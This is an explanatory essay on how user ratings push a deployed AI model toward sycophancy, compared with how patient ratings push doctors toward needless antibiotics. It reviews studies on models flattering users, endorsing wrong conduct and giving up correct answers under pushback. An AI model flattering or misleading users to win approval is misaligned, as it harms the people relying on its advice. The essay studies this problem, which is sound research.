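# Approval pressure on one deployed AI model compared with many human practitioners

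## Background: how ratings shape a profession and a deployed model

Doctors, teachers and financial advisers work for people who also judge them. Patients fill in surveys after appointments, students rate courses, and clients who dislike the advice go elsewhere. Users judge AI chatbots in a similar way, by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, and developers can use those clicks in training. Approval pressure is any incentive to act in ways that get people to give a good rating or come back.

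Much of the time, approval pressure does good, because people tend to like being served well. But people sometimes like things that don't serve them, and the effect may then depend on whether they are served by one AI model or by many thousand human practitioners. Practitioners differ from one another, and a profession changes slowly. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users may run on a single learned rule, so a habit that wins approval could reach all of those users at once. It is not obvious how much this difference matters, and the answer depends on how ratings shape the profession and the model.

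### What a deployed model is

A language model takes in text and produces text in reply. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training. A deployed model is one that the developer has made available to users.

A model's policy is the learned rule by which it turns an input into a response. It is written as a function π(y | x), the probability of response y given input x. Every user of a given model version gets answers from the same π, but the wording can still differ between users. Because π gives probabilities, the same question can produce two differently worded answers on two tries. The input x also contains more than the user typed. It usually includes a system prompt, meaning standing instructions the developer places ahead of the conversation, and it may include the user's saved preferences or notes from earlier chats.

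Doctors treat patients differently depending on what is in their files, just as a model responds differently to different users. But a second doctor will decide how to treat a patient by a different rule, formed by a different career, while a second chat with the same model version applies the same rule as the first.

### How post-training works

Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a usable one and can use ratings to do so. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the post-training steps for the models in ChatGPT, the company's chatbot. The account dates from May 2025, and training methods change, but it is unusually clear about where user ratings enter the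 process.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which OpenAI trains the base model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses, some by human writers and some by existing models. This step doesn't require user ratings, but the taste of whoever picked the examples affects the result.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the developer gives the model prompts, scores its responses, and adjusts its weights to make higher-scoring responses more likely. These scores are called reward signals. OpenAI uses several at once, which measure things such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the Model Spec (its published statement of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The choice of signals and their relative weighting both shape the model's final behaviour.

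OpenAI's account gives no formula for combining the signals. The simplest one that fits the description is a weighted sum:

R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)

Here each r is one reward signal and each w is its weight. An invented example shows why the weights matter so much. Suppose there are only two signals, a quality score with weight 1 − w and a user-liking score with weight w. A user submits a business plan with a hole in it. A candid response scores 0.8 on quality and 0.5 on liking, and a flattering one scores 0.6 on quality and 0.9 on liking. The totals are:

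- candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w
- flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The two are equal when w is one third. Training favours candour on this prompt when w is lower and flattery when it is higher. The threshold would differ between prompts, so as w rose, training would start to favour flattery in the close cases first and in the clear-cut ones last, if at all.

A model can become flattering without anyone intending it if a developer adds a training signal that dilutes the others. OpenAI believes that a new signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data helped do this in its April 2025 update to GPT‑4o, a model then in ChatGPT. But a developer that ignored the ratings would lose information because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

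Ratings can also affect a model through the choice of which version to release, a route that is easier to overlook. Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test in which it gives a candidate version to a small number of users and compares the results with those of the existing version. The measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. A developer that chose among candidates on these measures would be selecting for approval even if its reward signals included no user feedback.

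### Approval pressure and sycophancy

Approval pressure is an incentive, and it exists whether or not anyone gives in to it. For example, a doctor whose bonus depends partly on patient scores may lose a few points by refusing a patient who asks for antibiotics for a cold, even though antibiotics do nothing against viruses. In a chatbot, the pressure exists if user ratings feed into a reward signal and users tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

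An approval-winning habit is a recurring behaviour that raises ratings whether or not it serves the person who gives them. The doctor has such a habit if writing the prescription becomes routine. The best-known example in AI models is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user when the facts or the user's interests call for something else. A chatbot does this when it congratulates the user with the faulty business plan on a bold idea, as does a doctor who nods along when a patient describes four drinks a night as moderate.

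OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation of the April update, used the phrase "overly flattering or agreeable". A fuller account a few days later also included validating a user's doubts, fuelling anger, encouraging impulsive acts and reinforcing negative emotions. The wider description seems better, because someone who checks only for compliments would miss an answer that contains no praise but assures an angry user that his sister is out to get him.

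Agreement alone doesn't show that a model is sycophantic, because the user may be right, and many worried patients deserve reassurance. A good answer and a sycophantic one can get the same thumbs-up, so an observer needs some standard other than the rating to tell them apart, such as the facts of the case or how things later turned out for the user.

Timing makes this worse, because a user can rate an answer seconds after reading it, long before the business fails or the sister stops calling. OpenAI blamed the April episode partly on too much attention to short-term feedback, and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. The problem is milder for practitioners, at least those who see the same people for years. The family doctor who dismissed the four drinks may still be treating the patient when the liver tests come back.

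### Two routes to change

In a hypothetical town with forty doctors and a new patient survey, some doctors notice that refusing antibiotics lowers their scores, and they begin to refuse less often. Others don't notice, or notice and don't change. Each doctor learns from their own patients' ratings. A few doctors retire, and newcomers bring habits from elsewhere. Patients drift towards the doctors they like, and juniors copy the senior partner. The share of doctors who have started refusing less often rises or falls by one or two doctors at a time, and for most of that time the town has a mix of both kinds.

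These forty are not fully independent. They may have read the same textbooks, they follow the same guidelines, and a hospital group that ties pay to the survey can pressure all of them at once. But they are different people, and some will resist the pressure.

A thumbs-down click leaves a deployed model unchanged. The developer may store it with other users' clicks and may use them the next time it trains, and users get the result when the developer releases a new version. In the year after GPT‑4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Each involved new post-training and often combined many small adjustments that the company had first tested separately. A habit stored in the model's weights therefore stays the same between releases and can change all at once with a new one.

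The developer can also change the model's behavior without further training by rewriting the system prompt, which alters the input x in every conversation but leaves π unchanged. This is quicker than training and can also reach everyone.

A doctor in a town where patients prize bluntness will learn to be blunt, and a doctor elsewhere may learn the opposite. When a developer trains one policy on everybody's clicks, what pleases users in one place can shape the answers users get in another. But the pooled data contain far more evidence than any one doctor will see. If a habit does harm in one case in ten thousand, a single practitioner has almost no chance of spotting the pattern, while a developer that looks for it might find it.

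The developer also has to approve a model before releasing it, and can hold it back. A profession has no equivalent step, so forty doctors can gradually drift towards easier prescribing without anyone approving the change.

### How many people the largest assistants serve

ChatGPT has the largest weekly user count that a developer has published for an assistant of this kind. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put it at 1.2 billion in late September 2026, up from the company's figure of 500 million in the spring of 2025. In early December, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the count was still above 1.2 billion and that more than 100 million of those users were paying.

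These are counts of accounts and browsers more than of people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points to a footnote in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers. The study counted logged-in users by their credentials and everyone else by browser cookies, so someone who had two accounts, or who used a phone and a laptop without logging in, could be counted twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way, and nobody outside the company has a reliable estimate of how many people use ChatGPT.

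Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in October 2026 that the Gemini app had 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That number isn't directly comparable with ChatGPT's weekly count, since SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) shows that Google counts by the month. A monthly count includes people who use the app only once that month, many of whom a weekly count would miss. Adding the two totals would also be a mistake, because many people presumably use both apps.

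If each practitioner has 2,000 clients, it would take 600,000 of them to match ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. If a quarter of those users were duplicates, it would still take 450,000, so doubts about the count hardly affect the comparison. What people use ChatGPT for matters more. The summary in *What ChatGPT Users Want* puts guidance at 28.3% of conversations in the same 2025 study, about level with writing at 28.1%. Guidance is the part of the work that most resembles a doctor's or an adviser's. OpenAI itself has described many people as depending on "a single system for guidance".

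A deployed model's audience is also more varied than any one practitioner's. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that by June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly used a language other than English. A profession that doubles its clientele has to recruit people, who bring new habits with them, whereas a developer can serve more users by adding computers that run the same policy.

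If sycophantic answers harm one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users, they cause 1.2 million harms a week. But 600,000 practitioners serving the same people with the same failure rate would also cause 1.2 million on average. So if one model is worse than many practitioners, the reason must be something other than size, such as how the errors cluster, how fast they arrive or how hard they are to notice.

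### Two first answers, and a simplification

Uniformity can spread one mistake to every user. A patient who gets bad advice from one of forty doctors can ask another and has a fair chance of hearing something different, which may expose the error. When a single model serves everyone, a second user who asks the same question is likely to meet the same fault, and there may be no unaffected group to compare with.

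Uniformity may just as plausibly be an advantage. A developer that finds a fault in a policy and manages to correct it can give the correction to every user of that version. Getting 600,000 practitioners to drop a comfortable habit takes new guidelines, retraining and probably some retirements, and some practitioners will never drop it. On this view, the profession's variety consists partly of old errors that nobody can correct.

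Both answers assume "one model", which is a simplification. Several vendors offer models, so a ChatGPT user can put the same question to Gemini. A single vendor also runs several models at a time. IANS's *Gemini app now has 950 million monthly active users* (2026) reports that Google launched three new Gemini versions together in July 2026. During an A/B test, even users of the same product can be on different versions without knowing it.

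Personal settings also vary a model's behavior. ChatGPT users could already write custom instructions in 2025, and OpenAI was then planning to offer a choice of default personalities, on the grounds that one default can't suit every preference. These settings change the input and may change the tone a great deal, but they don't necessarily remove a habit the underlying policy has learned. OpenAI saw some cases in which the memory feature, which carries notes about a user from one chat to the next, made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

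The realistic comparison is between a profession with many thousands of members and a market with a few very widely used AI models, each of which adapts somewhat to the individual user. Models sold under different brand names may still make the same mistakes, and the more often they do, the less they count as separate advisers.

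## Checking that approval rewards the habit, and who is able to learn it

A habit can be common for reasons unrelated to ratings. A doctor may overprescribe out of caution, and a model may agree with its users because people often agree with each other in its training text. Researchers therefore have to check that a habit earns approval, by comparing the ratings of similar cases with and without it, before they ask whether approval spreads the habit further through one model than through a profession.

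### Antibiotics and five-star ratings

Medicine offers a fairly clean test because coughs and colds rarely call for antibiotics. Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, studied adults who had video appointments with Included Health, an American telemedicine company, in the year from May 2021. They included only visits that ended in a diagnosis of bronchitis or an upper respiratory infection, and excluded patients with a second condition that might justify an antibiotic. The company's 298 clinicians received 47,695 ratings for these visits.

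| Patient left with | Ratings | Five stars | One star |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic | 7,074 | 97.7% | 0.1% |
| Another prescription | 29,654 | 95.6% | 0.4% |
| No prescription | 10,967 | 92.4% | 2.4% |

Kambam and colleagues then adjusted for the diagnosis, the length of the visit and various facts about the patient and clinician. The odds of a five-star rating were 2.56 times as high with an antibiotic as with no prescription (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 3.23). For other prescriptions, such as cough medicine or a nasal spray, the odds were 1.55 times as high (1.34 to 1.79).

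Odds ratios make this effect look larger than it is. In the raw figures, patients prescribed an antibiotic gave five stars about 5 percentage points more often, and even among patients prescribed nothing, 92% gave five stars. Kambam and colleagues doubt that the difference is meaningful. The difference in one-star ratings is harder to dismiss. Patients prescribed nothing gave one star seventeen times as often as patients prescribed an antibiotic, so refusing may hurt a clinician more if the employer reacts to complaints than if it looks at average ratings.

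Clinicians chose who got antibiotics, so this wasn't a randomised trial, and patients left 30% of visits unrated. The company had also trained its clinicians to explain a refusal, so the reward for prescribing could easily be larger elsewhere. But prescribing cough medicine or something similar closed about three fifths of the ratings gap, so clinicians can apparently get most of the higher ratings without prescribing an antibiotic.

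Munoz-Plaza, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Integrating qualitative research methods into care improvement efforts*, interviewed nine doctors at Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large health system, about needless antibiotics for sinusitis. The doctors thought satisfaction scores played some part in prescribing but disagreed about how much. The health system offered them money for good scores. One doctor said a colleague who overprescribes probably has the best scores in the region. Another complained that refusing a patient antibiotics had earned her a black mark. Some give in because they expect the patient to keep asking until another doctor agrees.

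Nine volunteers can't show how common any of this is, but their accounts suggest that doctors rely on vivid evidence, such as a colleague's reputation or an angry patient. Doctors can't learn from either how prescribing affects their own scores.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

For models, the fullest evidence comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March. They first tested whether models take the user's side more than people do. They gave eleven models 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements in which someone describes doing something harmful or dishonest. Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000 posts. The researchers measured what share of the replies that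 took an explicit stance on the user's action endorsed it.

The abstract says that AI "affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans". That figure is almost certainly a difference in percentage points, judging by the tables in the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title. On the advice questions, the eleven models' endorsement rates average 87%, more than double the human rate of 39% and 48 percentage points above it. Models endorsed the user in 51% of the forum posts, where the human rate is zero by construction, and in 47% of the harmful statements, for which the tables give no human rate. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is 49. Most readers will take the 49% as a ratio and underestimate the result on the advice questions, because 49% more than the human rate of 39% is only 58%.

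These rates leave out replies that took no explicit stance, which made up more than half of each model's answers to the advice questions and 68% of the human answers. By the preprint's figures, explicit endorsement across all replies was about 25% for the average model and 12% for people. The models' rate is still double, but the gap is 13 points instead of 48. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's assistants.

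Comparing a model with a profession is also difficult because most of the human answers came from Reddit, where bystanders vote on a reply and the person who asked has no special say. A therapist whose client can leave is under more pressure to agree. Cheng and colleagues show that models were more affirming than strangers on the internet, but this doesn't establish that they are more affirming than practitioners who depend on their clients' approval.

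The evidence so far doesn't show that users reward the behaviour. Cheng and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's conduct as either justified or unjustified.

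In the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more in the right afterwards, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends, by half a point. Yet they rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of returning 13% higher.

To test whether the adviser had to be a machine, Cheng and colleagues told some participants in one of the imagined disputes that a person had written the reply. Those participants trusted it more than people who thought an AI had written it, but the supposed author made no significant difference to how far the reply swayed them. Sycophantic replies again raised trust and the wish to return, so flattery doesn't seem to be rewarded only when it comes from a chatbot.

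The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral reply for comparison. In the live experiment, the alternative to the sycophantic chatbot was instructed to find the user's actions unreasonable and morally unacceptable, and people unsurprisingly prefer support to condemnation. Cheng and colleagues say they left out neutral replies because readers often took them as agreement, which is a fair reason. But a developer usually chooses between a flattering answer and a tactful, candid one, and the reward for flattery could be much smaller in that comparison.

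### How much raters favour agreement

The data that developers train on suggest that it is smaller. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public datasets in which people compare answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, contains the choices of paid crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena those of ordinary users on an open website, and Community Alignment those of annotators in five countries. A language model scored every answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

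| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties are the most common result in every dataset. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer wins about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and a little over 52% in Community Alignment.

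Some of that preference is for agreeing with users who are right. In HH-RLHF, the gap was +14.5 points for valid factual claims and +3.4 for mistaken claims about morals or relationships. When users made mistaken claims of that kind in Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

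That seems fair for those two datasets, but the Chatbot Arena results suggest the opposite. The gap there was +23.4 points on mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, compared with +14.2 on valid factual ones. Chatbot Arena is also the dataset most like a thumbs-up button, because users vote for the answer they like. Paid annotators with careful instructions may hardly reward sycophancy, while users preoccupied with a quarrel may reward it quite a lot.

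A model can also become sycophantic without people voting on its answers. Developers increasingly let a language model grade answers against a rubric, a written list of what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to favour agreement, and had a model write rubrics for them. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on a rubric that emphasised the value and, separately, on one that emphasised its opposite.

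After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed when it shouldn't have 39.9% of the time with the emphasised values and 36.9% with their opposites. The gap was only about 3 points, but it had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10 and had the same sign for all 20 values. Values drawn at random gave gaps in both directions. So a badly worded rubric can have some of the same effect as approval from a flattered user, at least in one small model and with values the researchers had picked for the purpose.

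### Where in training sycophancy arises

Three papers from the autumn of 2026 raise a more basic doubt about whether preferences cause much of the sycophancy in models. They use open models whose developers publish checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training. The disputed stage is preference training, in which the developer shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the preferred one.

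Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three fairly small models. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

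Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that different ways of giving in to a user arise at different stages of training. Even base models lean towards a wrong suggestion in the prompt, and they lean further if it comes from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But they mostly keep a correct answer when a user merely doubts it. Post-trained models give up the correct answer more often, including those that have had only supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced the problem in one model family and worsened it in another.

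Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 models through 741 checkpoints and found that most already yielded to pushback before post-training, even when asked only "Are you sure?". A difference in set-up may explain the apparent conflict with Yao and colleagues, who let the model give its own first answer. Huang and Cai wrote that answer for the model and then challenged it, and a model may well give up a planted answer more readily than its own.

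Huang and Cai also found that a model's pattern of yielding on some questions and not others forms during post-training. For Tülu 3 8B, an open model, using the checkpoint from just after preference training to predict where the released version would yield removed 85% of the remaining error. Using a sibling model with the same base but different post-training removed 19%. A model's average score can therefore stay flat while it becomes more sycophantic about marriages and less so about history, and a developer that watches only the average would miss the change.

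These papers rule out the idea that models are neutral before preference training and sycophantic only after it, but approval may still be partly responsible. Yang and colleagues found that the preferred answers in the training data scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy in all three model families. Other models already trained on preferences had also written much of the fine-tuning text, so some of the early sycophancy may have come indirectly from approval, which Yang and colleagues had no way to trace. None of the three papers studied a company that feeds its own users' clicks back into training, as OpenAI did with GPT‑4o.

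Users reward agreement somewhat, and perhaps more when they are wrong about something personal. A developer that trains a model on their votes adds pressure to agree with users, which the model probably tends to do already.

### What a hundred ratings can show, and what a million can

If the reward for a habit is small, it matters a great deal who has enough ratings to notice it. Suppose a habit lifts approval from 50% to 52%. A practitioner with 100 ratings for visits with the habit and 100 for visits without it will see a difference of 2 points on average, but chance moves the observed difference around. Its standard error, which is the typical size of that chance movement, is

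√(0.50 × 0.50/n + 0.52 × 0.48/n)

where n is the number of ratings each way. With n = 100, this comes to about 7 points. The true effect is little more than a quarter of one standard error, and the practitioner has no real hope of picking it out. A developer with a million ratings each way has a standard error of about 0.07 points and sees the same effect at 28 standard errors.

Reaching two standard errors, the usual rough threshold, would take about 5,000 ratings each way, or 10,000 in total. A practitioner who collects 200 ratings a year would need fifty years. If one in 600 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users gave one relevant rating, that would supply two million in a week.

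If the telemedicine company's clinicians had shared the work evenly, each would have had about 24 ratings from patients with an antibiotic and 37 from patients with no prescription. The 5-point gap would then be about one standard error for a single clinician and about 17 for the whole company. The 17 is high because it treats every rating as independent. Kambam and colleagues' interval, which allows for differences between clinicians, puts the adjusted effect nearer 8 standard errors from zero. Either way, an employer can learn from its ratings what few of its clinicians could learn alone. Pooling therefore isn't unique to AI, though the employer would still have to get 298 clinicians to change what they do.

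A practitioner who can't detect an effect may still respond to it. If 1,000 practitioners each looked at their own 200 ratings and adopted whichever way of working scored better, a true effect of 2 points would lead about 610 of them to adopt the habit and 390 to avoid it. A developer that followed the same rule with two million ratings would almost certainly adopt the habit, and would do so for every user.

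Nobody at the developer needs to run such a test or even know that the habit exists. The developer can use all the clicks together to train a reward model, a second model that predicts ratings, and then train the assistant to score well on it. The reward model may detect a 2-point difference that no person has noticed.

How far the assistant then moves is a separate matter. The 28 standard errors measure how sure the developer can be, and the habit still pays only 2 points. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for straying from the starting policy π₀. In that case the best policy has a known form:

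π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", R is the total reward, and a larger β means a stronger penalty. Training towards this policy multiplies the odds of the habit by exp(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the habit's advantage in reward. Suppose β = 0.01 and the model starts with the habit in half its answers. If approval is the only signal, ΔR is 0.02, the odds rise about 7.4-fold, and the habit ends up in 88% of answers. If approval has a weight of 0.1 and the other signals score answers the same with or without the habit, ΔR is 0.002 and the habit reaches only 55%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a preference that the developer can detect with near certainty may still have very little effect on the model's behaviour.

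Other signals can also cancel a weak preference for the habit, as quality did for the faulty business plan when approval had a low weight. With weights of 0.9 for quality and 0.1 for approval, a quality penalty of just over 0.002 is enough. A weak preference should therefore rarely survive where a grader can check the answer, as in arithmetic. It is much more likely to survive in personal advice, such as how to handle a quarrel between sisters, because there is no answer key. If the grader there is a model whose rubric rewards supportiveness, the quality score may also favor the habit.

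## Measuring how alike the answers are

How much a rewarded habit matters depends partly on how many people get the same answer because of it, and on how varied human practitioners' answers would have been. Researchers can measure both by putting the same question to one model many times, to several models, and to a panel of practitioners, then comparing how much the answers vary.

### Binary entropy

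For a question with two possible answers, a common measure of spread is binary entropy. If a share p of the answers favours one option, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 0 when all the answers are the same and 1 when they split evenly. If 55 doctors in 100 would operate and 45 wouldn't, H(0.55) = 0.4744 + 0.5184, or about 0.993. If a model recommends the operation ten times out of ten, the entropy is 0. One dissenting answer in ten raises it to 0.47, so the first few dissenters have a large effect on the figure.

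Entropy doesn't record which option a model chose most often, so two models can both score 0 and always give opposite advice. Ten identical answers are also only weak evidence that a model always answers the same way, because a model that gave the other answer 5% of the time would still match on all ten about 60% of the time.

### Fifty dilemmas put to models and doctors

The most direct comparison of models with practitioners comes from Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* They built VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options that serve different values. In one, a very premature baby has severe bleeding in the brain, her parents want treatment to continue, and the doctor must continue intensive care or switch to comfort care. A language model drafted the cases, and doctors rejected 60 of the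 110 they reviewed.

Twenty-five American doctors chose an option in every case. Twelve models from twelve companies answered each case ten times, at a setting that kept the normal randomness in their wording. For 11 of the 12 models, the median entropy was zero. The doctors' median was 0.855, the entropy of an 18–7 split. The middle half of the cases ranged from a 22–3 split to a 16–9 split.

Models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the doctors most. The correlation between a model's entropy and the doctors' averaged −0.005 and never rose above 0.29, so a model's consistency is almost no guide to whether doctors would agree. A patient could easily miss this, because the models usually discussed values on both sides and then recommended the same option again.

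Chandak and colleagues checked whether the consistency came from how they asked the questions. When they dropped the instruction to choose, about 99% of answers still recommended one of the options. In a test on three models, rewording the cases changed the recommendation less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when they repeated the question unchanged. Reversing an ethically important detail, such as which treatment the patient preferred, changed the recommendation 23% of the time.

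Patients of these 25 doctors would get different advice depending on whom they saw, unlike patients who all used one model. This doesn't show that a model is more rigid than an individual doctor, because each doctor answered each case only once and might well give the same answer ten times in a row. The doctors were also unpaid volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres, so a broader panel might split differently.

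A model's answers can be consistent within one version but change in the next. In July 2026, Chandak and colleagues gave the same 50 cases to OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol, and its majority recommendation differed from the older GPT‑5.2's on 6 of them. The older version may have wavered on some of these. But six doctors would have to change their minds to reverse the panel's majority on a case split 18–7.

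### Preventive care and the minority view

Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026), in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, found a similar narrowing in more routine work. In a 2017 survey, 137 primary-care doctors had rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to bring up each of about a dozen preventive services with two fictional patients, both in a 40-minute visit and in a short visit with five minutes to spare. Avnat and colleagues gave each of seven models the survey 137 times, telling it each time to answer as a doctor of a particular age, sex and level of experience.

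The personas didn't produce anything like the doctors' variety. The table gives the median standard deviation of the ratings.

| Patient and visit | Doctors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| First patient, long visit | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| First patient, short visit | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Second patient, long visit | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Second patient, short visit | 1.33 | 0.53 |

The models matched the doctors 94% of the time on services the doctors largely agreed about, but only 21% of the time on services that divided them. For example, in the short visits, 38% of doctors would probably have raised diet, exercise and weight, compared with 8.8% of the models' simulated doctors, even though lifestyle changes were among the more valuable things to discuss.

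The models' narrower range of picks wasn't worse medicine overall, since several models picked services expected to add more years of life per service than the doctors' picks. It is also hard to know how much weight to give the personas, because a line about age and experience conveys little of a doctor's career. Most of the models were small ones from 2025, and a larger model might imitate a doctor better.

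### Separating doctors from their patients

In ordinary practice, doctors who prescribe more may simply have sicker patients. Researchers can separate the two with a multilevel model, in which the chance p that doctor j prescribes to patient i follows

log(p/(1 − p)) = α + βxᵢⱼ + uⱼ

Here x describes the patient, and u is the doctor's own leaning, which has variance σ² across doctors. The variance is hard to interpret, so researchers often convert it into a median odds ratio, exp(0.6745 × √(2σ²)). This is the median result of repeatedly picking two doctors at random and dividing the higher odds of prescribing by the lower. A value of 1 means the doctors don't differ.

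Swe, Ashley and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-prescriber variability in the decision to prescribe antibiotics to febrile patients*, had unusually good conditions for comparing doctors. Forty doctors at three clinics near Yangon, Myanmar, followed the same guidelines, and each patient with a fever saw whichever doctor was free next. Across 1,090 consultations, the estimated variance between doctors was 0.396, which gives a median odds ratio of 1.82. By the statistical model's estimate, the highest-prescribing quarter of doctors give antibiotics to more than 41% of such patients and the lowest-prescribing quarter to fewer than 23%.

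Adjusting for the patients' characteristics didn't shrink the difference between doctors. The median odds ratio rose to 2.23, though the two estimates have wide, overlapping intervals, and part of the rise may come from how logistic models scale. The patient still mattered more than the doctor. Only about 11% of the unadjusted variation was between doctors, while prescribing rates ranged from 15% to 76% depending on the result of a blood test for inflammation.

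Doctors elsewhere differ at least as much. *Prescribing style and variation in antibiotic prescriptions for sore throat*, which covers six countries, reports adjusted median odds ratios from 2.6 in Denmark to 6.8 in Kaliningrad, Russia. Prescribing seems to vary more between individual doctors than between workplaces. In the emergency departments in *Physician Feedback Reduces Antibiotic Prescribing for Uncomplicated Upper Respiratory Tract Infection*, the correlation between prescribing decisions was 0.156 at the doctor level and 0.011 at the hospital level. *Interpractice variability in antibiotic prescribing for acute respiratory tract infections* reports an adjusted median odds ratio of only 1.32 between practices for Australian trainees.

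Members of a profession can differ this much and still make the same mistake. Dyar, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Variations in antibiotic prescribing among village doctors in a rural region*, compared 18 doctors around one town in Shandong, China. For infections that were probably viral, the doctors' antibiotic rates ran from 33.1% to 88.0%, and a doctor who prescribed a lot in one year tended to do so the next. The researchers couldn't verify the diagnoses. A patient who sought a second opinion in another village might have found a much more careful doctor, but even the lowest rate was well above a European quality target of at most 20% for these infections.

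### Asking a second model

The equivalent for a chatbot user is to try another company's model. This helps less if the second model often makes the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong, using more than 350 models. Among 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, where questions had more options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

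Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, as did models with the same basic design. Larger and more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is worrying if it means the best assistants are converging on the same misconceptions. But part of the similarity may come from mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error, and such questions make up a larger share of a model's apparent errors as it improves.

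The problem appears to persist in more recent models. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models from nine providers. On a mixed set of questions, the correlation in errors averaged 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different ones. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38, so changing provider made very little difference. In a larger pool of 67 models from 21 providers, every model failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems.

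Legal questions are closer to what people ask for advice about. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a user who doesn't know the law has no reliable way to tell which one.

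Models differ in how far they share errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed pairs of answers from 38 models to measure how much structure two models' writing shared. Pairs with less in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten families of tests, though the relationship was modest. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen for this difference gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. A careful buyer could therefore get some benefit from variety, but probably not just by buying different brands.

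Many requests have no right answer, so researchers compare the content of the replies. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of 25 models. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then used these lists to score how similar the answers were. Unrelated answers score 0.1 to 0.2, and identical ones score 1. Different models' answers to the same prompt averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models.

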